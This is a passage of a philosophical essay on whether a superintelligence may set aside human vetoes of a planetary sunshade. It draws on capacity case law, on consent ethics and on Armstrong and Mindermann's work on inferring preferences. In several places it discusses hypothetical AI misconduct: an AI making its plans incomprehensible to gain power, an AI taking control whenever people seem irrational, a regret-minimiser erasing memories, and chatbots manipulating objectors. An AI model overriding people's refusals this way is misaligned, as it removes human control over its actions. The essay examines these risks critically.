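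Parents overrule a six-year-old partly so that she can run her own life at twenty, and even the despot Mill allowed was supposed to make himself unnecessary. If the bar depends on a superintelligence's abilities, nobody will ever grow up enough to meet it. That is a good reason not to justify a superintelligence's authority by comparing it to a parent's. Mill's exception also shows that a liberal rule gives little protection if the people who want to overrule others also decide who is mature enough to decide for themselves.

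### Raising the bar as the stakes rise

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed bar, but many bioethicists would vary it with the risk of the decision. James Drane proposed a sliding scale in 1985, under which a patient needs little decision-making ability to accept a safe and effective treatment but much more to refuse it at great risk to himself. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock developed the idea in *Deciding for Others* (1990). In their version, as the expected harm to the patient from acting on her choice increases, she needs more decision-making ability and the assessor must be more certain that she has it.

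A case in *The Separate Grounds of Competence* (Bromwich and Millum, 2026) shows the appeal of raising the bar with the risk. Medhi has moderate dementia and has given blood for years. He can't remember the difference between giving blood and giving plasma for long enough to compare them, so a strict test, close to the Act's four abilities, would stop him donating either. He also has leukaemia, and doctors offer him a place in an early trial that mainly measures a drug's toxicity. He is convinced the drug will cure him. A test lenient enough to let him give blood might also let him join the trial. A bar that rises with the risk would let him give blood but keep him out of the trial, which is what most people would want.

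Bromwich and Millum nevertheless reject the sliding scale, because a riskier decision isn't necessarily a harder one. A juggler who can manage three balls but drops the fourth cannot juggle four, whether or not four balls are more dangerous. They imagine a young woman with a mild cognitive impairment and acute appendicitis. She understands that surgery will save her life, and wants it. She doesn't understand the small, complicated trade-offs of an extra X-ray, but agrees to that too because it sounds like a good idea. The sliding scale could find her incompetent to decide about the surgery, where the stakes are high, but competent to decide about the X-ray, where they are low, which seems backwards.

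Defenders can answer that only refusing the surgery is dangerous, so the bar should be high only for refusal. But then the same woman may be competent to consent but not to refuse. Mark Wicclair raised this objection in 1991, a year after Charles Culver and Bernard Gert. If only one answer will count, it is odd to say that she has a right to decide. *Competence and Paternalism* (DeMarco, 2002) and *Patients’ Decision-Making Competence* (Schöne-Seifert, 2017) also criticise standards that vary with risk.

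Buchanan and Brock accept the asymmetry. On their view, the purpose of a finding of competence is to settle whether a choice should stand, not to measure a trait like height, so the harm the choice would do is relevant. Similarly, a tightrope walker may be good enough to perform over a net but not without one, even though the rope and the steps are the same. Buchanan and Brock can add that a patient who refuses has usually reasoned differently from one who agrees, so an assessor may find a flaw in one line of reasoning and not in the other.

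The most convincing reply is that a doctor should be more certain of a patient's ability when a mistake about it would do more harm. A doctor who is 60 per cent sure that the patient understands might reasonably accept her yes, but check again before accepting a no that would kill her. This doesn't imply that her ability changes with her answer. It also doesn't justify requiring more ability for a refusal, which is the part of the scale that critics dislike most.

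Culver and Gert think that a doctor may sometimes overrule a competent patient whose refusal is seriously irrational, but that he should admit he is doing this instead of declaring her incompetent. Under their approach, the sunshade's supporters would have to say openly that they are overruling a competent objector, and why.

### Whose harm, and whose estimate

Buchanan and Brock's rule counts only expected harm *to the patient*. If the assessor applied it literally to the sunshade, the woman with dementia might face a low bar, since she is unlikely to live long enough to suffer much from warming, while a healthy twenty-year-old objector would face a high one. That would be an absurd way to treat two people who are blocking the same thing. The designers could count harm to everyone instead, but a veto harms other people just as much when the objector is perfectly competent.

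Counting harm to everyone also raises the bar for both vetoes and assents. Refusing the sunshade leaves the planet to heat up, but accepting it could be disastrous if it blocks too much sunlight or breaks after people have come to depend on it. A consistent assessor would therefore have to examine assents as strictly as vetoes.

If the assessor applies a stricter test to whichever side is taking the bigger risk, the result depends on whose estimates it uses. Suppose the superintelligence predicts that warming will kill five million people without the shade, and puts the chance that the shade fails and kills 100 million at one in a thousand. Refusing then means five million expected deaths and accepting means 100,000. Refusing looks fifty times worse, so objectors get the stricter test. But suppose a careful engineer thinks the chance of failure is one in ten. By her estimate, accepting means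 ten million expected deaths, so the people who said yes should get the stricter test. If the assessor uses the superintelligence's figures, she faces a stricter test because she disagrees with them, and that disagreement may be her whole reason for the veto.

Bromwich and Millum's alternative to the sliding scale would treat the woman with dementia differently. They split competence into two rights that rest on different abilities. The power to give or refuse consent requires only that a person can value things, which means caring about them in a stable way and treating them as reasons to act. A claim against paternalistic interference also requires that the person can be responsible for her decisions. Their example is Donna Rayhons, an American woman with severe dementia. Her husband was tried in Iowa, and acquitted, for having sex with her after her nursing home decided that she could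 not consent. They argue that if she still valued her relationship with her husband, she could give valid consent, but her carers would have to judge whether sex was good for her overall.

Suppose the woman with dementia has loved bright summer light all her life and says, whenever asked, that they should leave the sun alone. On Bromwich and Millum's account, she may well be able to refuse, even if she cannot compare the risks. She may have no claim against people who overrule her for her own good, but the shade's supporters are acting for the planet's good, so they can't rely on that exception. But Bromwich and Millum are writing mainly about people's bodies, property and relationships, and it is not obvious that anyone has a comparable right over sunlight.

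### Actions nobody can understand

Most people could learn what a sunshade does with enough help. But suppose the superintelligence instead proposes to cool the planet by changing the chemistry of the oceans, and no human could understand how this works or what else it would do, even after years of teaching. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper calls a related problem "distance", which is roughly how hard it would be to explain to someone today what her extrapolated volition wants.

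One rule would be that nobody is competent to decide about such an action, so no veto counts. This rule follows from a test of understanding that does not also require impairment. It has some appeal, because parents vaccinate toddlers who understand nothing about vaccines, and humanity could lose a great benefit just because people can't understand it. But people who understand too little to refuse also understand too little to agree, so the superintelligence would have nobody's permission. Bromwich and Millum observe that a toddler has a right against bodily harm even though she cannot waive it. This rule puts all of humanity in the toddler's position, and the only party left to act as guardian is the superintelligence that wants to change the oceans. It would also gain power by making its plans harder to understand.

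Another rule is that the AI must explain an action or not take it. This extends the duty to help people decide, and it gives the AI a reason to look for plans that people can follow. The rule need not require people to understand the mechanism, which could mean an enormous loss if, for instance, the only cure for dementia depends on biochemistry that nobody can grasp. Glod notes that few passengers know how a jet engine works, but they fly anyway because they can be confident that it is safe. The AI might similarly have to explain only what would happen to people and why they should believe the forecast.

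Passengers have good grounds for their confidence, however. Glod mentions reputations, independent testers and the threat of lawsuits, and there have also been millions of earlier flights. An unprecedented change to the oceans would have no track record, and a court could not repair any damage afterwards. Independent testers could check the change only if they understood it or had some other way of catching errors. The superintelligence could build a record by making predictions people can check and starting with small trials it can reverse. If it could do neither, it should not act even under the looser form of the rule.

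The remaining option is to let people veto an action *because* they cannot understand it. A borrower who can't follow a contract is sensible not to sign it, and her confusion doesn't make her refusal invalid. An objector would need to understand only that nobody can explain the plan to her, which the woman with dementia could probably do. Unlike a duty to explain, this rule also lets people who trust the system go ahead. If the incomprehensible cure for dementia affects one brain at a time, each patient can accept or refuse it.

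For treatments like that, the right to refuse what you can't understand seems clearly the best of the three. It works badly for the oceans, because among eight billion people somebody would almost certainly use it, and every plan beyond human understanding would fail. A duty to explain the consequences and the reasons for trust looks better there, since the superintelligence can at least try to meet it.

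An emergency is the hardest case for that duty. If an asteroid were heading for Earth and only an incomprehensible action could stop it, most people would want the superintelligence to act. But they would still want it to act if one objector understood the plan perfectly and said no.

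## Testing whether the objection is irrational or deluded

An objector can fully understand a plan and still have a terrible reason for blocking it. One example is the man who thinks the sunshade is a weapon. If his veto is defective, it is because of his reason for casting it.

The objector's reasoning might be disordered, so that his decision doesn't follow from his beliefs. One of his beliefs might be a delusion, meaning a false belief that evidence does not shift and that his culture or religion does not explain. Or his conclusion might be unreasonable, however he reached it. These faults can occur separately. Someone with the delusion that the shade will burn his house down reasons soundly when he refuses it for that reason. A woman with all her facts right reasons badly if she refuses the shade because she wants the planet cooler and only the shade will cool it. A man who reasons clearly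 and has no delusions might still let a city flood rather than lose 1 per cent of his sunlight, which most people would call unreasonable.

English law tests for the first two faults, but only counts them if an impairment causes them. It does not test whether the conclusion is reasonable, because a capable adult is allowed to make an unwise decision. In the Court of Protection's *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), the judge said that a capable patient's decision about treatment "does not have to be justified to anyone".

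### *Re C*

The best-known English case on delusion and refusal concerns C, a 68-year-old man with chronic paranoid schizophrenia who had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. The Conversation's *Meet the man who gave you the right to say no* reports that he believed, among other things, that he was "a great doctor". In September 1993 he developed gangrene in his foot, and a surgeon gave him at best a 15 per cent chance of surviving unless his leg was amputated below the knee. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". He agreed to a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue, which worked. But the hospital would not rule out amputating in future, so he asked the High Court to forbid it.

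Mr Justice Thorpe divided a patient's decision about treatment into three stages, which The Independent's *Patient can refuse treatment* sets out: taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it to reach a choice. Schizophrenia had impaired the general capacity of C, the patient, but nobody had shown that he did not sufficiently understand the treatment he was refusing.

*The Right to Choose* (1994), a Singapore law journal's comment on the case, reports expert evidence that C had persecutory delusions as well as grandiose ones. There was no evidence that these had led him to blame his carers for the state of his foot. An outside psychiatrist could not tell whether C failed to believe that he might soon die because of his illness, ordinary conviction or both. The hospital therefore hadn't rebutted the presumption that C had capacity, so he kept his foot.

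C's own psychiatrist was sure he was not competent to decide. Thorpe rejected her evidence, partly because nobody had told her that the smaller operation had reduced the danger. He thought her belief that C would soon die had influenced her view of C's mind. The same could easily happen with the sunshade, since an assessor who expects a veto to kill millions may find it hard to believe that a sane person would cast it.

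Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Unwanted amputation and its likely aftermath* (2020) describes Mr Smith, who, like C, had paranoid schizophrenia and a blackened foot. He believed that a former neighbour was producing his symptoms with a gadget. Unlike C's delusions, this one was about the foot, and it was the reason he saw no need for surgery.

### *Banks v Goodfellow*

An older and more explicit rule comes from a dispute over a will. John Banks had spent time in an asylum in the 1840s. For years afterwards he believed that evil spirits pursued him and that a dead man called Featherstone Alexander still came to molest him. In 1863 he left his property to his niece, Margaret Goodfellow, who lived with him. He could manage his own money. At the meeting where he gave instructions for the will, he also worked out the rent for a lease and turned down a cheque because there was no bank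 nearby.

Some earlier judges had held that the mind is indivisible, so a single delusion made a will void, however remote it was from the will. Chief Justice Cockburn rejected this in *Banks v Goodfellow* in 1870. He reasoned that a person can be deluded about one subject and sound about the rest, and should be denied the power to make a will only if he cannot take account of what ought to bear on it. A delusion therefore invalidates a will only if it influenced the will or was likely to. Banks believed that a dead man was persecuting him, but this delusion had no connection with the niece who inherited under his will, so the will stood.

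Cockburn contrasted this with a man who thinks that people are persecuting him and leaves nothing to his child. Even if he never named the child as one of his enemies, it would be reasonable to infer that the delusion influenced his decision.

The Law Commission recommended in 2025 that the Mental Capacity Act's test replace the *Banks* test for wills. According to Legal Futures' *Electronic wills at heart of overhaul of 188-year-old law*, the Commission also wants the Act's Code of Practice to explain the elements of the old test, so those elements would probably survive the change.

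### When a delusion drives a veto

Both cases support the rule that a delusion counts only if it causes the decision. To apply it, the assessor has to ask whether the person would still refuse without the delusion.

The man who fears a weapon fails the test, because as far as anyone knows he has no other objection to the shade. Suppose instead that he has the delusion that he is the greatest astronomer alive, and vetoes the shade because he loves summer light. His delusion is about the sky, which is close to the subject, but it isn't why he refuses, so his veto should stand, as C's refusal did.

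The test is harder to apply when he has two reasons. Suppose he believes the shade is a weapon, and has also opposed tampering with the climate since long before he became ill. If the old conviction would have led him to veto the shade anyway, the delusion has made no difference. An assessor might find letters or old friends to confirm this, but often there will be no such evidence.

The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof, and the two cases differ on this. C's opponents had to show that he lacked capacity. In a will case, once a delusion is proved, Cockburn wanted the court to regard the will "with great distrust" and those relying on it to show that the delusion did no harm. Under that rule C might well have lost, since the expert could not say where C's disbelief came from. Cockburn's rule makes some sense for wills because nobody can question the person who made one. Objectors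 to the sunshade can explain themselves, so *Re C* is the better model.

The two judges were also protecting different things. Cockburn defended the freedom to make a will by arguing that a rational will generally distributes property better than any fixed legal rule. If vetoes deserved respect for that reason, a superintelligence could claim to decide better than any objector, sane or not, and there would be little reason to respect anyone's veto. *Re C* rests on self-determination, which doesn't depend on the patient choosing well. But C was deciding about his own leg, so his argument only partly supports an objector to the sunshade.

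The definition of a delusion excludes the religious objector's belief, because his religion explains it. Judges can apply this exclusion even to people who are mentally ill. Mental Health Law Online's *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B [2015] EWCOP 60* quotes the judge's view that Mr B's religious beliefs did not deserve to be described as delusions, because "they are his faith".

Judging a belief partly by how many people share it seems unfair to anyone who holds a strange belief alone. A psychiatrist may treat one man's belief that the sun is sacred as a symptom, though the same belief would count as a religion if a million people held it. The distinction is defensible if popularity is evidence about the cause of a belief. People usually pick up common beliefs from their neighbours, while someone who arrives at a belief alone is somewhat more likely to have got it from an illness. But that is only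 a reason to look more closely at the solitary believer, who may have reached his belief through long thought.

### Disbelief and "lack of insight"

The man who fears a weapon rejects what everyone tells him about the shade. The English courts recently had to decide how much such disbelief proves.

Sudiksha Thirumalesh was a 19-year-old with a rare and incurable mitochondrial disorder. Her hospital wanted to move her to palliative care. BBC News' *Parents of woman who died win appeal in NHS battle* reports that she wanted to raise money for an experimental treatment in Canada. The experts who assessed her all thought she had capacity. The first judge nevertheless decided that she lacked it and, according to Hill Dickinson's *The relevance of a person's belief in their illness and prognosis*, described her refusal to accept her doctors' prognosis as a "delusion".

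She died in September 2023, and the Court of Appeal overturned the finding the following year. Mental Health Law Online's *Hemachandran v Thirumalesh [2024] EWCA Civ 896* summarises the rule. Where there is an "objectively verifiable medical consensus" about what will happen, a patient who doesn't believe it *may* be unable to understand or weigh it, but her disbelief does not settle the question. So believing the information, the second of Thorpe's three stages, is no longer a separate requirement. Wheeler, in *Testing mental capacity*, quotes the appeal judge's conclusion that "this remarkable young woman" had capacity and was entitled to her wish to "die trying to live".

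Doctors can check a prognosis against what happened to earlier patients. Nobody has lived under a planetary sunshade, and if only the superintelligence can run the climate model, its forecast isn't a consensus that others can check. Disbelieving the forecast should therefore be even weaker evidence of irrationality or delusion than disbelieving a doctor.

Psychiatrists have a broader term, "lack of insight", for patients who don't recognise that they are ill. *Insight Under Scrutiny in the Court of Protection* (Gurbai, Fitton and Martin, 2020), a survey of 412 published judgments, describes insight as a patient's self-awareness of illness or impairment. Critics usually object that psychiatrists treat agreement with them as insight, and record it as a further sign of illness when a patient says she isn't ill or doesn't need the drug. *Informed consent is a bit of a joke to me*, a study of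 patients' experiences, cites research which found that lack of insight was the most significant predictor of incapacity in psychiatric care. It also says that psychiatry has no consistent definition of insight, which is worrying when lack of insight predicts incapacity so well.

In *CT (Capacity), Re*, Theis (2025) heard an appeal about whether CT, a man in his fifties with a childhood brain injury and a long history of homelessness, could make decisions about his care. In the nine assessments before the first judge, the doctors found that CT lacked capacity, while the social workers and the local authority's assessors found that he had it. When two doctors and a social worker assessed him together, they still split by profession.

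The first judge sided with the doctors. He had added to the information CT needed to weigh the fact that CT had several mental impairments and that these affected his decisions. CT's barrister pointed out that this was circular, since the judge was in effect finding that CT could not weigh his impairment because of his impairment. Theis agreed on appeal. She still allowed assessors to rely on insight, but according to Mental Health Law Online's *CT v London Borough of Lambeth [2025] EWCOP 6 (T3)*, they must record what they mean by it and how it affects the person's ability to make the particular decision.

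That seems right. A man who doesn't know he keeps forgetting his insulin can't plan for it, so insight matters to his decision about living alone. But CT had told one assessor that he could no longer go back to the street, because "I can't do anything without help". This suggests he knew his situation fairly well, whatever he thought of his diagnoses.

A superintelligence could make the same mistake about everyone. Suppose its list of relevant information includes the claim that humans are prone to bias and the superintelligence is not. Anyone who hears this and still refuses has apparently failed to weigh her own limitations, so people could pass the test only by dropping their objections.

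### Preference or error?

To decide whether a veto results from a delusion or bias, an assessor must separate what the objector wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that nobody can do this from behaviour alone.

They describe a person by two components. Her reward function, *R*, scores outcomes by how much she values them. Her planner, *p*, turns those scores into actions, and it contains all her good sense, biases and blunders. Together they produce her policy, π, which is a complete account of what she would do in every situation:

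p(R) = π

An observer can at best see a person's policy, π, and wants to know her reward function, *R*. But for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy regardless. So even an AI that could predict everything a person would ever do could not tell from this what she values.

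Two accounts can explain why a retired teacher vetoes the sunshade. In the first, she gives untouched sunlight a score of +1 and a cooler planet −1, and her planner picks the option with the highest score, which makes her a rational person who values untouched sunlight. In the second, the scores are reversed and her planner picks the option with the lowest score, which makes her an irrational person who values cooling.

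The second account seems unrealistic, since nobody gets everything backwards, but there are more realistic versions of it. She might want a cooler planet and be sensible about everything except large objects overhead, which panic her. Or she might want a cooler planet but care even more about leaving the sky alone. In both versions she gives money to flood relief, installs solar panels and vetoes the shade, so her behaviour doesn't show which is true. Therapy wouldn't settle it either. If she came out of treatment in favour of the shade, one assessor could say that it had cured a phobia and another that it had changed her values.

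Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simpler of two explanations of the same data, as scientists usually do, does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation. Reversing both the scores and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so the backwards account of the teacher is about as simple as the original. Some of the simplest accounts are absurd, such as that she is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does, or that she wants nothing. An account that most people would recognise needs a longer program, because it has to specify each human bias and how strong it is. They argue for this last claim without proving it, though it is hard to doubt.

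Looking inside the person's brain might work better. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show which calculation she had made, but only if the labels in it meant what they seemed to mean. A human brain would also have to be interpreted, and it has no labels.

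Yet people judge each other's rationality every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, or beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. No observation can establish these assumptions. For example, an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay for something, and nearly everyone regards this as a bias rather than a taste for matching numbers.

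Rationality tests are still possible given this result. An assessor who assumes that panic is an error can discount the teacher's veto if she is plainly panicking. But the assessor can't claim to have discovered the error in the data, because somebody had to choose the assumption. People agree that being swayed by irrelevant numbers is an error, but they disagree about whether reverence for the sun is one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such judgments vary between cultures and even within one person. A superintelligence trained on human writing would presumably pick up both the shared assumptions and the disagreements.

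They also show why an AI might have an incentive to find errors. In their model, an AI trying to maximise a person's reward function does better by taking control away from her whenever she is less than fully rational. They acknowledge that the model does not yet capture self-determination, so a screen built on it would need a separate reason to leave the teacher in control.

Later work has reduced the problem but not removed it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews attempts to build more realistic models of how people's choices depart from their preferences. Some researchers add known biases by hand, such as the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Others try to learn the biases from data as a separate step, which has run into serious practical difficulties. One group's experiments confirmed that a wrong model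 of human behaviour can produce large errors about what people want, and that better models reduce those errors. Skalse and Abate work out how wrong a model can be before its conclusions fail. They think nobody will ever realistically remove all the ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains, and a veto over the sun does not fall within one.

### Predicted regret

People often recognise their own mistakes by regretting them, so regret might supply the missing assumption. In *Normative assumptions*, a follow-up post, Armstrong considers treating expressed regret as true information about what a person wanted. He imagines someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone at random and then says whether they are happy with it. If they are happy with the sword and unhappy with the phone, the assumption implies that they value the sword more. If they also tried to get the sword, they are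 probably rational.

Armstrong endorses this only with reservations. People are polite about presents from their relatives, so the AI would need a detailed account of when to believe them. Without one, it would again struggle to tell people's biases from their values. He also warns against creating a "regret-minimiser", which might build the shade and then make sure nobody remembered how bright the summers used to be.

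A further difficulty is that a screen must decide about the shade before anybody has regretted anything. It would have to use *predicted* regret, and discount a veto if a better-informed version of the objector would withdraw it. Yudkowsky's Fred fails this test when he picks the wrong box. The test handles the misled woman well, since her only reason for objecting is a mistake.

But under this rule her refusal blocks the shade only if the AI predicts that her better-informed self would refuse too. Her objection just gives the AI a reason to make that prediction, and the prediction decides the outcome, so she no longer has a veto in any ordinary sense.

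The forecast may also have no single right answer, because either choice may change the retired teacher into someone who approves of it. If the AI builds the shade, she may get used to it and be glad of it after ten years. If it doesn't, she may spend those years enjoying the sun and be glad that she refused.

The best reply is that if the AI's forecast about her is accurate, her values still decide what happens, not the AI's preferences. Mill gave the classic example in *On Liberty*. A man is about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says a bystander may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river.

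But a sunshade takes years to build, so the AI has time to correct the misled woman's mistake and ask her again. If its forecast is right, she will withdraw the veto and nobody needs to discount it. If she still refuses after hearing the evidence, the forecast was wrong. The AI could insist that she is not yet well enough informed, but by then "better informed" would mean little more than "agrees with the AI". C's surgeon booked the amputation for five days ahead in the hope that C would change his mind, but C still refused.

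That leaves people whom nobody can inform, such as the woman with dementia. The AI may have to guess what she would say, and it cannot check the guess.

### Vetoes that count only if they are reasonable

Some philosophers have based theories of morality and politics on giving everyone a veto but counting only reasonable objections. They were writing about human beings, so applying their theories to the sunshade extends them beyond their original subject.

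T. M. Scanlon argues in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other* that people should live by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He tests whether a rejection is reasonable by comparing the burden a principle places on the objector with the burdens the alternatives would place on other people, taken one at a time. Suppose the religious objector would have to worship under a sun he thinks people have defiled, while a farmer in a river delta would lose her home to the sea without the shade. If her burden is heavier, his rejection is unreasonable. He also can't object merely that the sun is sacred, because Scanlon counts only reasons about how a principle affects somebody.

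Scanlon's test still protects an objector. It compares effects on individuals, so small benefits to each of eight billion people do not together outweigh one person's grave loss. If the shade would only make summers more pleasant for everyone else but would kill one man with a rare light-dependent illness, he could reasonably reject it.

Scanlon distinguishes the unreasonable from the irrational. He imagines neighbours negotiating over water with a landowner who controls nearly all of it and hates anyone questioning his position. It would be reasonable for them to claim a minimum supply as their right, but making the claim might be irrational, since it could anger him. Likewise, the religious objector can be unreasonable in Scanlon's sense even if nothing is wrong with his mind. Someone who overrules him on this ground is making a moral judgment about competing burdens and doesn't need to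 claim that he is irrational or deluded.

*The Order of Public Reason* (2011), by Gerald Gaus, is more favourable to the religious objector. Gaus argues that a moral rule has authority only if every "Member of the Public" has sufficient reason to accept it. These Members are idealised versions of real people. They have done a respectable amount of good reasoning but keep their own values, including religious ones. The misled woman's idealised self would probably drop her objection, but the religious man's would probably keep his.

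Gaus also limits vetoes by letting a Member defeat a rule only if she thinks it is worse than having no rule on the matter. Preferring a different rule isn't enough. An engineer who wants a better design for the sunshade, for example, could block the present one only if she thought that having no sunshade would be better. A screen could adopt this requirement without examining anyone's mind.

David Estlund asks who decides which objections count. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he argues that a political justification must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. This principle must also be acceptable to all qualified people, so they must accept the line between qualified and unqualified. Estlund calls this insularity, meaning that each member of the group must recognise the right of all members, and only members, to reject a proposal.

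Suppose the shade's designers decide that only people who accept mainstream climate science are qualified. One climate scientist accepts the science but thinks that religious objections should count too. She is qualified under this boundary and rejects it, so the boundary fails. The designers can widen the group to satisfy her, or they can exclude her as well and explain why a climate scientist is unqualified.

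Insularity is a useful check, but a sect whose members all think that only members count would pass it. Estlund recognises that more than one group can be insular, and concludes that the principle picking out the qualified group must be *true* as well as accepted by the group. The designers of a screen would therefore have to defend their boundary as correct, and could not merely point out that everyone inside it agrees.

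### Whether the filter assumes its conclusion

The American political philosopher John Rawls wanted liberal principles to be acceptable to all reasonable citizens, but his reasonable citizens already accept the basic commitments of liberalism. In a 2000 essay, Marilyn Friedman objected that this settles the result in advance, and that the people it excludes are still subject to the government's power. Similarly, if accepting the sunshade's purpose is part of being reasonable, all reasonable people will accept it.

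David Enoch's *Against Public Reason* (2015) makes a related point about idealisation. Theories like Gaus's are attractive because they take seriously the actual people who disagree with a law. But once a theory relies on what improved versions of those people would accept, it is no longer clear that it respects the people the law coerces. The religious objector standing under the shade would take little comfort in learning that a hypothetical version of himself had agreed to it.

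Jonathan Quong, in one reply, accepts that the filter has moral content. He thinks political liberalism is meant to work out what people who already accept freedom and equality can justify to one another, and was never meant to win over people who reject those ideals. This answers the charge of circularity, but it helps less with a sunshade, which would also affect the people left out of the conversation.

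Gaus can answer Enoch by keeping the idealisation modest. If the AI corrects only the misled woman's mistake about farming, she could probably recognise the idealised version as herself. If it also replaces her distrust of powerful institutions with confidence in them, she probably couldn't, and Enoch's objection applies in full.

Any theory also seems to need some filter on objections. Hardly anyone thinks that a sadist should be able to stop a rescue because he enjoys watching people drown. Excluding his objection requires only a small moral assumption, which many people who disagree about nearly everything else would accept. But excluding anyone who doubts the superintelligence's climate forecast would require assuming most of what is in dispute. It would also disqualify the careful engineer who puts the shade's chance of failure at one in ten, even though the others need to hear her estimate.

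## Testing whether the objection results from manipulation

The woman misled about farming by a rival's chatbot passes every test described so far. If her veto is defective, it is because somebody lied to her. An assessor would therefore have to investigate the rival as well as her, and she couldn't clear herself just by doing well in an interview.

### Three conditions for an autonomous decision

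The ethics of informed consent deals with similar worries about patients. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) analyse consent as *autonomous authorization*, meaning that the patient autonomously gives the doctor permission. To be autonomous, an action must be intentional, made with understanding, and free from other people's control. Autonomy comes in degrees, so a decision can be autonomous enough without being perfectly so.

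For a veto, intention is usually the easiest condition to meet. Somebody who taps "refuse" thinking he is declining a software update has not vetoed anything, but all four objectors to the sunshade mean to stop it. The misled woman does worse on understanding, since she is wrong about the effect of the shade that matters most to her. Freedom from control is harder to judge, because the chatbot's lie falls somewhere between a friend's good arguments against the shade, which wouldn't control her, and a landlord's threat to evict her unless she refuses, which would.

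Faden and Beauchamp also consider a fourth condition, authenticity, which requires a person to have reflected on her motives and accepted them as her own, but they keep only the other three. A screen that required authenticity could disqualify the religious objector because he never questioned the faith his parents taught him. It could also disqualify most people who inherited their politics.

All of this is difficult to apply to vetoes because ethicists developed it to test consent. *Informed Consent*, an encyclopedia entry, lists seven elements of consent, and the last two are a decision in favour of a plan and the authorization of that plan. If a patient's consent turns out to be defective, her doctor has no permission to operate, and a defective refusal doesn't give him permission either. A veto rule, however, lets an action go ahead unless somebody validly refuses, so a defective refusal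 has the same effect as consent.

### Explaining the risks of refusing

Rena Truman died of cervical cancer in 1970, aged 30. Her family doctor, Claude Thomas, had treated her for six years. He said he had often told her she needed a smear test, which would probably have revealed the tumour in time to save her. She put it off, at least twice because she couldn't afford it. Thomas never specifically told her that going without it could kill her. Her children sued him and lost.

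In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), the Supreme Court of California overturned that result by four votes to three. It held that when a patient declines a test, even a risk-free one, the doctor must tell her about any risk of declining that a reasonable person would want to know about. Thomas had argued that people who reject expert advice should ask about the consequences themselves. The majority replied that patients who refuse know no more about medicine than patients who consent.

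A superintelligence under the same duty would have to tell every objector what warming will do without the shade. The dissenting judges feared that doctors would spend most of their day explaining tests to healthy people, but a machine that can talk to everybody at once would not have that problem.

But the judges did not treat Truman's ill-informed refusals as void. Her children had also argued that a doctor who fails to perform the test should be liable as a matter of law. The court rejected this because the patient must ultimately decide which procedures to undergo. Her refusals stopped the test even though she may not have understood the danger, and the jury had to decide whether her doctor was to blame for her not understanding it. By analogy, an objector who has heard nothing about floods should keep her veto until somebody tells her about them.

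A superintelligence could also abuse the duty. A sufficiently vivid account of flooded cities might frighten someone into dropping a sound objection. In *Scalere v. Stenson* (1989), the California Court of Appeal held that the duty arises only when the doctor has proposed some treatment. A superintelligence with the same limited duty could control which dangers people heard about by choosing what to propose.

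### *Re T*

In *Re T* (1992), the English Court of Appeal considered a refusal that another person had influenced. Miss T, who was about twenty and 34 weeks pregnant, was in hospital with pneumonia a few days after a car accident. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness who believed that blood transfusions were sinful. Miss T had never joined the faith and had recently told her father that she didn't belong to it. Yet she twice said she did not want a transfusion, each time just after being alone with her mother and before any of the staff had suggested one.

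She asked whether the hospital could use something else, such as sugar solutions. A doctor said it could, though these carried oxygen less well, and the staff reassured her that she was unlikely to need blood. She then signed a refusal form that nobody had read or explained to her. Her baby was stillborn and her condition became critical. Her father and her boyfriend went to court, and the hospital gave her the transfusion.

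The trial judge, Mr Justice Ward, found that Miss T's mother had influenced her but had not destroyed her power to choose. He still allowed the treatment, because he found that Miss T had never meant her refusal to cover an emergency in which she might die. All three appeal judges agreed that the hospital had acted lawfully. Two of them, Lord Donaldson and Lady Justice Butler-Sloss, added that abundant evidence supported a finding that her mother's influence had invalidated the refusal.

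Lord Donaldson said that it doesn't matter how strongly others persuade a patient, provided the decision is still her own. Doctors should ask whether she means what she says or is "merely saying it for a quiet life", and consider how tired, ill or depressed she is and how close she is to the persuader. On that test alone, the misled woman would keep her veto, because she was well and the chatbot was a stranger.

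But Lord Donaldson treated misinformation as a separate ground. He said that misinforming a patient, even innocently, may undo either a consent or a refusal, and that a refusal lapses if it rests on an assumption that proves false. This fits the misled woman, as long as somebody can prove her assumption false. Independent scientists could probably refute the claim that a slight dimming will end all farming in her country. But if the chatbot had told her that harvests would fall by 5 per cent, perhaps nobody could refute it before the shade was built.

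Lord Donaldson also said that if a patient can no longer speak, her doctors may ask what she meant her refusal to cover, but they may not conclude that she would have changed her mind. He thought drawing that conclusion would deny her right to decide. A superintelligence that discounted a veto because it predicted a change of mind would be doing what he forbade.

Ward examined the depth of Miss T's faith, noting that she had attended services only to please her mother and lived in a way the religion condemned. This was reasonable because she was unconscious and he was trying to work out how far her refusal extended. The same inquiry would be dangerous in a screen, because a religious objector could lose his veto for not practising his religion faithfully.

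The other danger is that someone could abuse the rule. Much of the false reassurance came from the hospital, which then relied on the court's finding that the patient had been under a false impression. Nobody accused the doctor of deceit, but a less scrupulous party could mislead an objector and then ask the assessor to discount her veto because she was misled. The shade's supporters could even run a crude chatbot that argues against the shade, to contaminate their opponents' reasons. A screen would need to bar anyone from benefiting from misinformation they had spread, and the assessor would need to ask whether the objector would have refused without it.

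### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. On one account, manipulators deceive people. On another, they bypass a person's reason, for instance by exhausting her. On a third, they exploit a weakness, such as loneliness or fear. The accounts often classify the same influences as manipulative, but they differ on three versions of the chatbot.

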